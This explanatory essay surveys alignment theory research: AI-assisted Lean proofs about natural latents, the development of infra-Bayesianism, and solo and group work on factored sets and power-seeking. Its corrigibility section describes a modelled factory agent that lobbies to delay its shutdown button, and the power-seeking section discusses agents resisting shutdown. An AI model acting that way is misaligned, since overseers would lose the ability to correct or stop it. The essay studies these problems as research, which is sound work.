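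The failures also show why Lean mattered so much. Without it, the researcher with the unreliable proof would have had to read dozens of versions to find out whether any worked. In a similar case, a mathematician who is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem asked two language models to write an exposition of some classic papers, then passed it to a team with an AI formalization tool. Within about a day, the team told him that one of the exposition's claims was false and gave him a counterexample.

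AI also helped refute a conjecture in the discussion of Lorell's theorem. The contributor who extended the theorem to more variables disliked how it sums the errors. He would have preferred a result giving a deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the stochastic one and redundancy errors at most a constant factor larger. A reader who admitted that he couldn't follow the mathematics posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5.

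The counterexample uses the noisy bit again. Λ reveals X with probability 1% and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 99% of 0.531, or about 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to 1% of 0.469, or about 0.005 bits. A latent that never changes has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, just over the limit. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times those of Λ. This ratio grows without bound as the probability that Λ reveals X approaches zero. The contributor agreed that his version was false and started on a weaker one.

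Here someone without the relevant expertise supplied a correct piece of mathematics to an expert. The contributor decided what to ask and still had to judge that the mathematics was right.

### One person directing AI on other proofs

Some mathematicians have used AI to translate existing proofs into Lean, which is easier than finding new ones. One of them used an AI system to formalize the basic theory of the nonlinear Vlasov equation, which describes how a large cloud of particles moves. He chose the definitions, decided how to break up the argument and dealt with gaps in Mathlib, while the AI wrote the proofs. The main theorems took about a week, and the whole project took about a month and produced 299 declarations. He left it to the mathematician to judge whether each written statement was the intended theorem.

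The lecture on auto-formalization describes a project that used several AI systems at once to formalize a paper. The paper claims that the number 1 and one operation, exp(x) − log(y), are enough to build every function on a scientific calculator. Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, proved 84 of the 88 pieces it received. GPT Pro suggested a way around a problem with the tangent function that had held up the work for days. The human set the scope and had the final say, but wrote no Lean proofs by hand. The finished project has 100 public theorems.

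That human also had to decide what some of the theorems should claim. For positive x, exp(½ log x) equals the square root of x, but at zero Lean's convention makes it equal 1 instead of 0. The project therefore proved that for every x some formula gives the right value, without claiming that one formula works for all x. The same change in word order would have ruined Lorell's theorem, but here it kept the claim accurate.

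Min and colleagues note that a human formalization of the prime number theorem took a year and a half, while an AI-assisted formalization of a sharper version took three weeks. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's contribution, because the newer project could use a much larger library and a detailed plan written by experts. But the cost has clearly fallen since 2025, when Altair judged that putting even two known theorems into Lean was too expensive. Larger teams are also building tools for open problems. Ju (2026) and fifteen co-authors, for example, combine one AI agent that reasons in ordinary language with another that verifies the results formally.

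The main limitation for a solo alignment researcher is probably that no one can state a theorem in Lean until its basic concepts have been defined there. Natural latents over finite sets require little more than sums and logarithms, which Mathlib has. Many other alignment theories would need new definitions, and Min and colleagues warn that current methods do not attempt to build a whole theory from its foundations.

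### A proof that its author had not studied

Lorell did not publish the argument in ordinary prose, and joked that it was unfit for human company. One reader asked why such a simple claim should be so hard to prove, and suggested that the conjecture might be unnatural, or that there might be a missing theory in which the proof would be short. If so, the Lean proof might contain hints of that theory. Lorell replied that he had no idea. He hoped a simpler proof would reveal some insights and thought the current one might already contain them, but he hadn't gone through its internals very carefully, which he called "both a cost and selling point" of using Lean.

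Wentworth and Lorell know from the new theorem that considering only deterministic latents loses little, but they couldn't learn why from its first proof. That is a considerable drawback for an agenda that is trying to understand abstraction. The false proof had at least seemed to offer an insight about latents that divide the world into blocks.

Another commenter asked whether a constant of 500 would be more useful than 1771. The answer was that a proof close to the true value would probably reveal much more about the structure of the problem, since a proof that gives 500 when the truth is 2 must go through steps that have little to do with that structure. The researcher who had given up on Fable promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant. The proof with C below 7 comes with a readable outline, so people may learn something from it. The contributor who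 extended the theorem had used many tokens on the problem but little of his own time, and he didn't think the theorem mattered much for the wider agenda.

Of the three suspected shortages, the case offers the most evidence about expertise. Wentworth and Lorell worked together in 2025, as did Gillen and Harwood, but neither pair could prove the conjecture. One person using language models proved it in about a month. The shortage was therefore more likely one of skill at proving, or of patience to try a huge number of approaches, than of company. Lean also supplied the checking that the authors had lacked, since it would have rejected the false step about resampling.

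But the models started with a precise conjecture. Wentworth and Lorell had spent years arriving at it, with help from their critics, and had already decided that it was worth proving. Their experience is much weaker evidence about agendas that have not reached this stage. The mathematician who proposed formalizing alignment research in Lean concedes that the field currently needs good definitions and conjectures more than it needs proofs. Tools like Lean can't make up for that shortage, as a smaller project illustrates. *SGC* is a Lean library about random systems by a self-taught programmer with a background in music, who steers an AI and uses Lean as a "falsification engine" against self-delusion. He can use Lean to check whether his theorems follow from his definitions, but he still has to ask other people whether the definitions are good.

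Lorell had recently learned that his method resembled the plans of Resolution, a new nonprofit founded by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. Resolution wants to automate much of alignment theory and has a $160 million grant, described in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. An agent foundations team that wants to continue MIRI's tradition of theoretical work announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that it had joined Resolution.

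Resolution's founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models are worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove. They plan to bring many of their researchers together in Berkeley, because they believe science moves fastest when talented people work in the same building and talk regularly.

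## Infra-Bayesianism: a mathematically trained founder, a co-author and trainee scholars

Wentworth had his central ideas for years before he had formal definitions for them, and other people wrote out the first proofs. Vanessa Kosoy, by contrast, could state and prove theorems from the start. Her learning-theoretic agenda seeks mathematical guarantees about how learning systems behave. Since 2020 its best-known part has been infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for cases where the true environment may lie outside the agent's hypotheses. The agenda has produced a great deal of mathematics, but Kosoy did not finish the kind of result she had expected to put in the first paper until 2024, which suggests that expertise alone is not enough to make such agendas move quickly.

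Her background was in software engineering rather than academia. When AXRP interviewed her in March 2021, she had worked as a software engineer for more than 15 years, had started on alignment about five years earlier, and had written three papers. She submitted her master's thesis in 2024, well after the main theory was in place.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe, and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight. As observations come in, weight moves to the hypotheses that predicted them best. If one hypothesis is exactly right, theorems guarantee that the learner's predictions will converge on what actually happens. Learning theorists call this the realizable case. In the non-realizable case, every hypothesis is wrong, and there is no such guarantee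 without strong extra assumptions.

For example, suppose a learner thinks a coin has either a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, considers the two equally likely and assumes the tosses are independent. In fact the coin alternates, starting with heads. After each heads, the learner favors the 60% hypothesis and gives the next toss a 52% chance of heads. That toss lands tails, and the learner considers the two hypotheses equally likely again. It will never notice the pattern, because neither hypothesis allows for one.

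Adding more hypotheses would fix this example, but Gelb (2025) points out in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that no learner can allow for every possible environment. Kosoy also argued on AXRP that an agent's hypotheses must be simpler than the agent, because it has to compute what they predict. None of them can therefore fully describe the agent, let alone a world that contains it and others like it.

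Infra-Bayesianism therefore allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless string of bits, and a hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. It doesn't cover the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a rule too complicated for any computer. A Bayesian would have to assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too. Formally, the partial hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that give every even-numbered bit probability 1 of being 0.

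### Betting on an urn

A set like this is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. When there are only two outcomes, it is an interval of probabilities. The agent has no probabilities for the members themselves, so it judges each action by its worst expected reward over the set κ and picks the action whose worst case is best:

a* = argmaxₐ min_{P∈κ} E_P[r(a, b)].

Here b is the unknown state of the world and r(a, b) is the reward for action a in that state.

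In her thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) illustrates the rule with a classic experiment by Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People usually value a bet that pays $100 more when it is on the first urn than on the second, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red can explain this, because a bet on red and a bet on black together always pay $100, so a Bayesian's values for the two must add up to $100 for either urn.

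Suppose an agent believes only that between 40% and 60% of the balls in the second urn are red, and somebody offers it, for $45, a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn. Its expected profit from accepting lies between −$5 and $15. Under the worst-case rule it refuses, because −$5 is worse than the $0 it gets by refusing. A Bayesian who thinks the colours are equally likely expects a profit of $5 and accepts. The worst-case rule values the bets on red and black at $40 each, a total of only $80, which fits people's caution.

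The agent can do better by tossing a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on. It then wins half the time whatever the mix, for an expected profit of $5. Kosoy notes that with sets of probabilities, a random choice can be strictly better than every fixed one, which is never true for a Bayesian.

An infra-Bayesian learner normally has many of these sets and an ordinary prior over them. If the true environment belongs to one of the sets, the learner can discover and exploit the corresponding property without ever knowing the rest of the environment.

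### An update rule that remembers the other branch

Kosoy took the convex sets and the worst-case rule from an existing field, imprecise probability, although she told AXRP that she had barely read any of it when she had the idea. With those sets alone she had no satisfactory way to update beliefs. Diffractor and Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), show the problem with a small game. (Diffractor is the name Alex Appel uses on LessWrong.)

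An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It may be playing either of two games, and it has no probabilities for which. In the copying game it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the reversing game it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" after tails is never worse, so the agent only has to decide what to say after heads. Its expected rewards, before it sees the coin, are:

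| Answer after heads | Copying game | Reversing game | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one game and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan. To prevent this, Appel and Kosoy have the agent record what the tails branch was worth, which is 0.5 in the copying game and 0.25 in the reversing game. Adding half the reward from the heads branch to these values gives the figures in the table again.

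Each member of an infra-Bayesian set consists of a distribution P, a scale λ that reflects how probable the observations were, and a constant b that records the value of the branches that did not happen. The member assigns a reward function f the value λE_P[f] + b. An infradistribution is a set of such members that meets some technical conditions. If the set has a single member, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

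The worst-case rule also helps with environments that predict what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Appel and Kosoy let the predictor predict anything but give the agent an infinite reward if the prediction is false. The worst case then never involves a false prediction, so the agent plans as if the predictor were right and takes only the closed box. They first treated this as a trick, but later found that they could assign an empty set of possible outcomes to a false prediction. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the infinite reward follows. The method still fails in some versions where the predictor responds to what the agent would do in a situation that never arises.

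### What Appel contributed in 2020

The joint sequence grew out of a paper and several posts Kosoy had written about "incomplete models", an earlier version of partial hypotheses that dealt with predicting sequences rather than acting. Appel found the posts interesting and thought they deserved a short summary in one place. When the two went into the details, the idea turned out not to work, partly because they could find no good way to update a set of environments. Kosoy then came across more general objects that included the old ones as special cases, and the planned summary turned into five months of joint research.

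By their own account, Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas and theorems, while Appel typed everything up and "fleshed out the proof sketches". They wrote that the sequence would not exist without both of them. Kosoy had plenty of mathematical skill, but also had unfinished proofs and an idea with a hidden flaw, and both problems came to light once someone else wanted the details. Unlike Wentworth at the time of the 2023 review, Kosoy soon had a replacement.

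Appel probably contributed time and a second opinion more than technique Kosoy lacked. Kosoy's 2021 article on infra-Bayesian physicalism came with two long posts of proofs, and the proofs in her thesis fill more than 100 pages. She could evidently write out difficult arguments herself, but doing so for every idea would have left her much less time for new ones.

It is harder to tell how much outside checking the 2020 work received. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts on the subject, lists 62 comments on the opening post and none on the sequence's five posts of proofs. Those five posts would take about two and a half hours to read at the site's estimated speed, which is probably too fast for mathematics. Some people may have gone through the proofs elsewhere, since the authors organized a group reading on a chat server. Still, the comment counts fit the pattern from the resampling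 proof, where readers discussed the result but almost nobody worked through the argument in public.

### Regret, and a thesis with one author

Learning theorists judge an algorithm by its regret, the difference between what it earns and what it could have earned with full knowledge. Suppose one slot machine pays 50 cents a round on average and another pays 60. A player who alternates between them for 1,000 rounds expects $550 instead of $600, so the regret is $50. The average loss per round shrinks toward zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but not if it grows in proportion to that number. Problems in which a player repeatedly chooses among such machines, or "arms", are called bandits.

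*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* has Kosoy as its sole author. In her version, each arm has a convex set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary may pick a different one every round. The player doesn't know the sets at first. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that someone who knew them could guarantee. The regret after N rounds is N·V minus the lowest expected total reward the player could get under any adversary behaviour the sets allow. This is a modest standard because it compares the player only with the best guarantee, ignoring any higher reward that might be possible against a less hostile adversary.

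One of Kosoy's examples is a town where residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average number of trips is fixed but unknown, while the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights. The town wants to set the lights to minimize drivers' waiting time. A standard bandit model would require a stable average waiting time for each setting of the lights, whereas Kosoy's requires only a stable average for the total number of trips and lets the split vary arbitrarily.

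Her algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that are still consistent with the evidence. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the arm that would be best if that hypothesis were true, repeating it until the average outcome rules out much of the list. Then it picks again. If the chosen hypothesis is too optimistic, the player either gets the guaranteed reward anyway and loses nothing, or sees outcomes that help rule the hypothesis out.

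The main theorem bounds the regret of this algorithm by

Õ(R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C),

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. D_Z is the dimension of the space that describes the hypotheses, D_W is the number of linear conditions each one puts on the average outcome, and C is the range of the rewards. R measures the size of the hypotheses in a suitable scale. S is the sine of an angle, and it is small if a hypothesis only grazes the edge of the space of possible outcomes.

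For a fixed family of hypotheses, regret grows roughly as √N. With 100 times as many rounds, it becomes about ten times as large, so the average loss per round falls to about a tenth. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, and other researchers had already proved that no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than √N for those, so only the logarithmic factors and the other constants could be improved. Kosoy also proved that regret grows only as log N if every hypothesis that could mislead the algorithm predicts outcomes at least a fixed distance from the true ones.

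Kosoy told AXRP in March 2021 that the first infra-Bayesian paper would probably prove regret bounds in a basic setting such as bandits, and that she and Appel already had some for toy problems. The thesis is dated May 2024, and some of the delay came from the mathematics. A natural first hypothesis is an inequality, such as "this arm pays at least 40 cents on average". Kosoy says in a footnote that she tried such hypotheses early and that they often give poor bounds. The thesis includes a family of them in which regret must grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension. For D = 11 that is N^0.8, and the exponent approaches 1 as D increases. Her main theorem therefore requires equations rather than inequalities.

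Her advisor was Shai Shalev-Shwartz, a learning theorist whose textbook Gelb cites for the impossibility of considering every environment. He could presumably spot errors that most forum readers would miss. Kosoy acknowledges little other help in the text, though she credits Felix Harder with suggesting the proof of one side result, which she left out. In bandit problems, the player's actions do not change the state of the world, and she hoped that later work would extend the theory to reinforcement learning, where they do. In April 2025 she and Appel followed the thesis with a joint paper on robust online decision making.

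### Fifteen authors build an agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues turned the theory into a working program in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The paper has fourteen equal first authors and a mentor, Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago, and the research programme SPAR supported the work. Neither Kosoy nor Appel is an author. The group could take the exact definitions of infradistributions and updates it needed from posts, whereas Jenner, Lang and Chan had to ask Wentworth what he meant.

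The group first confirmed that an infra-Bayesian agent with a single distribution behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in all four test environments. The next test had two arms whose chances of paying out could change every round, between 30% and 70% for one and between 40% and 80% for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of one pair of chances, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice. In a version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1, the agent took one box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, the break-even point.

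The last experiment is more informative because it includes a case where caution is expensive. One arm pays 1 with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world that is all there is to learn. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is also a trap that occasionally costs 1,000 (on 1% of pulls, judging by the reported regrets). The infra-Bayesian agent treats "safe" and "risky" as possibilities without probabilities. The Bayesian agents assign them probabilities, which may be badly wrong. For the agents that always choose the arm they currently rate highest, the results were:

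| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided disaster without an accurate prior, but it did no better than a Bayesian agent that had one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times as high as the Bayesian agent's. The better arm yields 0.4 more reward per round, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent picked the worse arm 99 times to avoid a trap that almost never existed.

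The size of this loss depends partly on what the agent is compared with. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against a player who knows whether the world is safe. Under the definition in Kosoy's thesis, regret would be measured against the best reward anyone could guarantee without knowing that, about 0.3 per round, and the agent did at least that well. An engineer who expects mostly safe conditions will still care about the lost reward.

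### Who added what

The table below follows the LessWrong index for the dates of posts. Several people use pseudonyms there.

| Date | Who | Work | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Kosoy | Paper and posts on incomplete models | Early form of partial hypotheses, for prediction |
| August 2020 | Appel and Kosoy | Opening sequence | Core definitions, update rule, basic theorems |
| December 2020 to April 2021 | Appel | Three long posts on inframeasures and infra-beliefs | Further theory |
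| November 2021 | Kosoy | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | New theory with proofs, but no loss bounds |
| February to April 2023 | David Matolcsi | Critical review and three other posts | Criticism and exposition |
| February 2024 | "Yegreg" | *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* | Application |
| May 2024 | Kosoy | Thesis on bandits | Regret bounds |
| May 2024 | "hannagabor" | *Infra-Bayesian haggling* | Application to bargaining |
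| April 2025 | Marcus Ogren | *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* | Variant of Kosoy's theory |
| April 2025 | Appel and Kosoy | Paper on robust online decision making | Further theory of learning |
| May to December 2025 | Gelb | Introductory sequence, then an article on Newcomb-like problems | Exposition with proofs, then an application |
| May 2026 | Aryal and colleagues | Working agent | Implementation and experiments |

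Kosoy and Appel produced most of the central theory, and later arrivals mainly explained, applied or criticized it. Some of the applications continued work that Kosoy had left unfinished. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she described a way to derive the usual predictions of quantum mechanics. Her hypothesis fixes the probabilities for each possible measurement separately and leaves the correlations between results unspecified. She believed she could prove that this works, but outside some simple cases she had only sketched the argument. Yegreg, who had taken part in a MATS research sprint, published a long article on the subject almost two years later.

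Matolcsi, who came to the agenda through MATS, posted *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in February 2023, along with a comparison of infra-Bayesian and classical learning theory's performance guarantees. In April he objected more specifically that infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle, which he considered a problem. The principle belongs to infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent has beliefs about which computations the universe runs. It makes the worst case the one with the fewest computations, so an agent that follows it can never wish that a computation had not run, even if that computation simulates someone in pain.

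This objection concerns what the theory values, so checking the proofs would not have answered it. The principle is also hard to give up, because Kosoy's derivation of quantum mechanics relies on it. Ogren's non-monotonic version came two years after Matolcsi's post. More broadly, it is unclear whether the theory matters in practice, since real AI systems would at best approximate infra-Bayesian agents. Kosoy guesses that understanding the ideal agents better would still provide useful insights into real ones.

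### More questions than people

Kosoy's definitions were precise enough for others to criticize, teach and program. Her agenda's main problem was probably that she opened questions faster than a few people could answer them. In 2021 she listed embedded agents, game theory, logic and regret bounds as future directions. A year later she added quantum mechanics and a conjecture that agents in the same universe would come to agree with each other. She also told AXRP that nobody had yet proved loss bounds for physicalism, although she could outline simple ones. One was that an agent able to find out which universe it is in with a free experiment should do as well as if it had known from the start. It was also "very much open", in general, how hard it would be to compute an infra-Bayesian agent's decisions.

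Her method tends to produce such a list. She starts with the strongest simplifying assumptions that leave something nontrivial to prove, solves that version, then removes the assumptions one at a time. Each problem therefore leads to several harder ones, all of which she expects to have to merge eventually. When asked in 2022 about complementary research, she could not name much that others were actively doing. That April, an advertisement on LessWrong sought a mathematician to work on the agenda, so a shortage of skilled collaborators was evidently a practical concern even with a skilled founder.

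Newcomers also found the material hard to read. Appel and Kosoy warned in 2020 that their sequence required readers to learn many new concepts that built on one another, and that nobody could get through it in one sitting. By the end of 2025, other people had written or filmed at least eight introductions. A 2022 job advertisement for someone to explain the theory got 130 points from readers, while the theory's opening post got 111. In 2023 Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. This should have been feasible, since a worst-case decision has the same mathematical structure as a game against an opponent who wants the player to lose.

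Further progress on the theory made this worse. In a later review of the opening post, one of its authors wrote that he kept finding clearer ways to see the theory, could now explain much of it better from scratch, and was working on a constantly updated textbook. The post now has a note that its notation is obsolete and recommends Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. Gelb's sequence, which appeared in 2025, five years after the theory, covers the motivation and the basics of reinforcement learning before introducing any new objects.

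It is less clear how learning theorists regard the work. Kosoy wrote her thesis under a learning theorist, and a workshop at a 2026 reinforcement learning conference accepted the paper by Aryal and colleagues. Mainstream theorists also study closely related problems. Kosoy knew of a paper by other researchers on reinforcement learning in zero-sum games whose setting is equivalent to an infra-Bayesian one. But the agenda's results seem to spread slowly even among people who work on it. Aryal and colleagues cite five works on infra-Bayesianism, all forum posts. Three of their four experiments are on bandits, but they cite neither Kosoy's thesis on bandits nor her 2025 paper with Appel.

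## Contrasting cases: precise results by one author, and groups without them

Both Kosoy's agenda and the theory of natural latents became more exact after a co-author joined, but that doesn't show the co-author was necessary. If working alone is what keeps alignment ideas informal, people working alone should rarely produce precise results, and people working together usually should. A precise result here means a theorem or worked-out mathematical theory, rather than a sketch or an incomplete definition. Several other bodies of work in the field could contradict this prediction.

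### One person's proof about an off switch

An AI agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist when authorized people change its goals or switch it off. Corrigibility is hard to build into a capable agent, because an agent that maximizes a score will usually get a lower score if people change what it maximizes. In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors listed five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. They proved that the designs they had considered failed one of the five, and left the problem open.

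Koen Holtman worked on the problem alone in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), which lists his city, Eindhoven, but no employer. His running example is an agent in charge of a car factory that makes ten cars per time step. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide that petrol cars were a mistake and press a button, after which the agent loses 2 for each petrol car it makes. But the agent can also make one fewer petrol car and lobby to delay the decision. If this delays the button by one step, the agent gives up 2 but gains 10, because it earns 20 instead of 10 for one more step. In Holtman's simulations, an agent with that much influence lobbies until almost the end of the factory's life.

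His remedy is a one-off payment to the agent when people press the button:

payment = V_N − V_S.

V_N is what the agent would have earned from then on without the press, and V_S is what it can earn after the press. With ten steps left and no discounting, the agent would have earned 200 and can now earn only 100, so it receives a balancing reward of 100 and ends up with 200 either way. Lobbying still takes 2 from its total but no longer gains it anything. Stuart Armstrong, one of the 2015 authors, had already had the idea that the agent could compute a balancing reward itself. Holtman changed the formula and proved that the new version worked.

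He proved that the agent chooses exactly the same actions as an agent with only the first set of goals before the press, and as one with only the second set afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent always chooses an action that leaves its reward function intact, that the rewards do not depend on which agent collects them, and that the physics of the world does not react to which reward function the agent contains. The first assumption excludes worlds where the agent cannot prevent damage to its reward function, or where it is offered a large enough bribe to change it.

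Holtman had no co-author, but he checked his work with a simulator, which he wrote alongside the model and the proofs so that each could correct the others. He also used it to compare payment formulas. In one simulation, the corrected agent would not give up a single car to protect equipment that it would need only after the button press, because it plans as if the press will never come. Holtman added a penalty to fix this, and a sixth requirement to the original five. In the first version of the paper, rounding errors in the simulator made the press come one step late in a few runs. The second version, from April 2020, corrects this and uses more familiar notation, but its proofs are the same in substance.

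The result is weaker on the fourth requirement, that any sub-agents the agent builds must also obey shutdown commands. Holtman's agent avoids building an unstoppable petrol-car line, but it has no reason to avoid an unstoppable line for petrol engines, because the rewards count only finished cars. He assumes that advanced agents will have their own reasons to keep their sub-agents under control. By April 2020 he had also found an agent that provably met all six requirements and was still less corrigible than he wanted. The list of requirements was therefore incomplete even though the theorem was correct, and a proof assistant could not have detected the omission.

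An outside reader might have noticed this sooner, though Holtman needed less than a year. Isolation seems to have hindered him little in other ways. He learned only after finishing the simulator that a recent review had recommended building such tools. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) cites a related paper of his in the proceedings of an artificial general intelligence conference, so he also had some contact with other researchers.

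### Garrabrant's theorem, with colleagues down the hall

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) also has only one author, Scott Garrabrant, but he wrote it at MIRI. He wanted to infer the order of events from probabilities without first being told which variables matter. The standard approach, Judea Pearl's causal graphs, starts from a given list of variables and has trouble when some of them are functions of others.

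Garrabrant describes a set of possibilities as a product of separate factors. If a symbol may be 0 or 1 and either blue or green, there are four possibilities and two factors, number and colour. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and one variable comes before another if its history is a strictly smaller part of the other's. Suppose "bleen" means a blue 0 or a green 1. Whether a symbol is bleen depends on both factors, so colour comes before bleenness. Garrabrant suggests that this is partly why colour is the better concept.

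Extra information can tie factors together. If someone learns that two coins landed the same way, the result of either one now depends on both factors. Garrabrant therefore defines a history given Z, which has to include any factors that knowing Z has tied together. His main theorem is that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z)

for all values x, y and z and for every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. This equation says that X and Y are independent once Z is known. One can therefore find out which independences will survive any change in the probabilities just by looking at how the set is built.

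The proof turns every event into a polynomial whose variables stand for the values of the factors. If the equation holds for all the distributions, its two sides must be the same polynomial. A polynomial breaks down into irreducible polynomials in only one way, and Garrabrant uses this to show that X and Y share no factor.

Garrabrant probably could not have taken much of this from a neighbouring field. A set of four elements has four factorizations, and a set of twelve has more than 13 million. He was surprised to find that the sequence of these counts was missing from mathematicians' online encyclopedia of number sequences, and he added it in April 2021.

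But Garrabrant was far from isolated. MIRI supported the research, and he thanks eight people for discussion and feedback, including Alex Appel, Kosoy's co-author. He had also written earlier theoretical papers with colleagues. A list of contributions published three years later credits another of the eight, Sam Eisenstat, with ideas and examples that grew into the theory, and with developing the ideas further with Garrabrant. The 2021 paper does not list Eisenstat as an author, so counting names on papers will overstate how much people do alone.

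### What changed when five people joined him

That list comes from Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), *Factored space models*. The paper has six authors and presents the same theory in new terms. Garrabrant had already stated the central theorem exactly and proved it, so the paper is not an example of a solo idea that became exact once others joined. Matthias Mayer recast the ideas and found a more elegant proof. Magdalena Wache wrote most of the paper and worked out how the theory relates to causal graphs. Leon Lang, who had written out one of Wentworth's theorems for the 2023 review, developed the exposition of the proof. Holger Dell gave regular feedback and edited the paper in detail.

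Garrabrant and colleagues made the theory much easier to connect to existing work. For example, a factored space can correctly represent some sets of independences that no causal graph can. Suppose that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its particles, and that a thermometer reads it with some noise. Once the temperature is known, the individual energies give no further information about the reading, and once all the energies are known, neither does the temperature. If a causal graph represented both facts, the rules for such graphs would imply that the reading is independent of the temperature and the energies, which is false. Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to turn any causal graph over finitely many values into a factored space, so that the standard theorem about independence in graphs becomes a special case of theirs.

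They also strengthened the theorem by showing that it is enough to check independence for all distributions in some small region. This works because the independence condition is a polynomial equation, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. But the paper still deals only with finite sets. Garrabrant conjectured in 2021 that his theorem also holds for finitely many factors with infinitely many values each, and the six authors did not settle this.

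Having six authors did not prevent a small error either. To show how independence can be accidental, they take two fair coins with sides 0 and 1, and a third variable that is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. The third variable is independent of the first coin. They then write that this stops being true if the first coin shows 0 with probability 51%. It stays true, because the second coin is still fair and so the coins match half the time whatever the first one shows. They needed to bias the second coin instead. If it shows 0 with probability 51%, the coins match 51% of the time when the first shows 0 and 49% of the time when it shows 1. Nothing else in the paper depends on the example, but people who already know the point of an example tend to miss this kind of mistake.

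### A theory of concepts and its interpreter

Eisenstat later produced a theory of his own, condensation, which addresses much the same problem as natural latents. Abram Demski, who had written with Garrabrant about agents, set out to popularize it in *Condensation*. Information theory usually deals with how briefly one can record everything. Condensation also accounts for people wanting to look up only part of the record at a time.

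Suppose one question requires facts A and B, and another requires A and C. The three facts take 100 pages each and don't overlap. A single compressed archive takes 300 pages, but a reader has to go through all of it to answer either question. With one book per question, each answer takes only 200 pages, but both together take 400, because A is in both books. With separate books for A, B and C, either answer takes 200 pages and both together take 300. The book for A works like a latent variable, since it contains exactly what the two questions share. In a follow-up, *condensation and relevance*, Demski compares ordinary compression to mashing everything together and condensation to sorting it into droplets.

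Unlike Lorell and Appel, Demski joined when the theory already existed. The follow-up came out of conversations with Eisenstat, but in it Demski explained that theory and referred readers to Eisenstat's paper for the technical details. Like Garrabrant, Eisenstat had institutional support, since he listed MIRI as his affiliation on the 2024 paper. The theory therefore counts as one author's work, but it is weak evidence about isolation.

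### Turner and the tendency to seek power

Alex Turner's work on power-seeking looks more like a case of others making an idea exact. Several writers had argued that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Critics replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the argument into a claim about Markov decision processes, which are models of an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power that a state s gives the agent as

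POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R is a reward function, V* is the most reward the agent can collect in total from s, and γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The agent has no control over the reward for being in s at the start, so the formula subtracts it.

Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent gets the same reward forever, so the power is 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, it gets the larger of two such numbers, which averages 2/3. With three such options, the power is 3/4.

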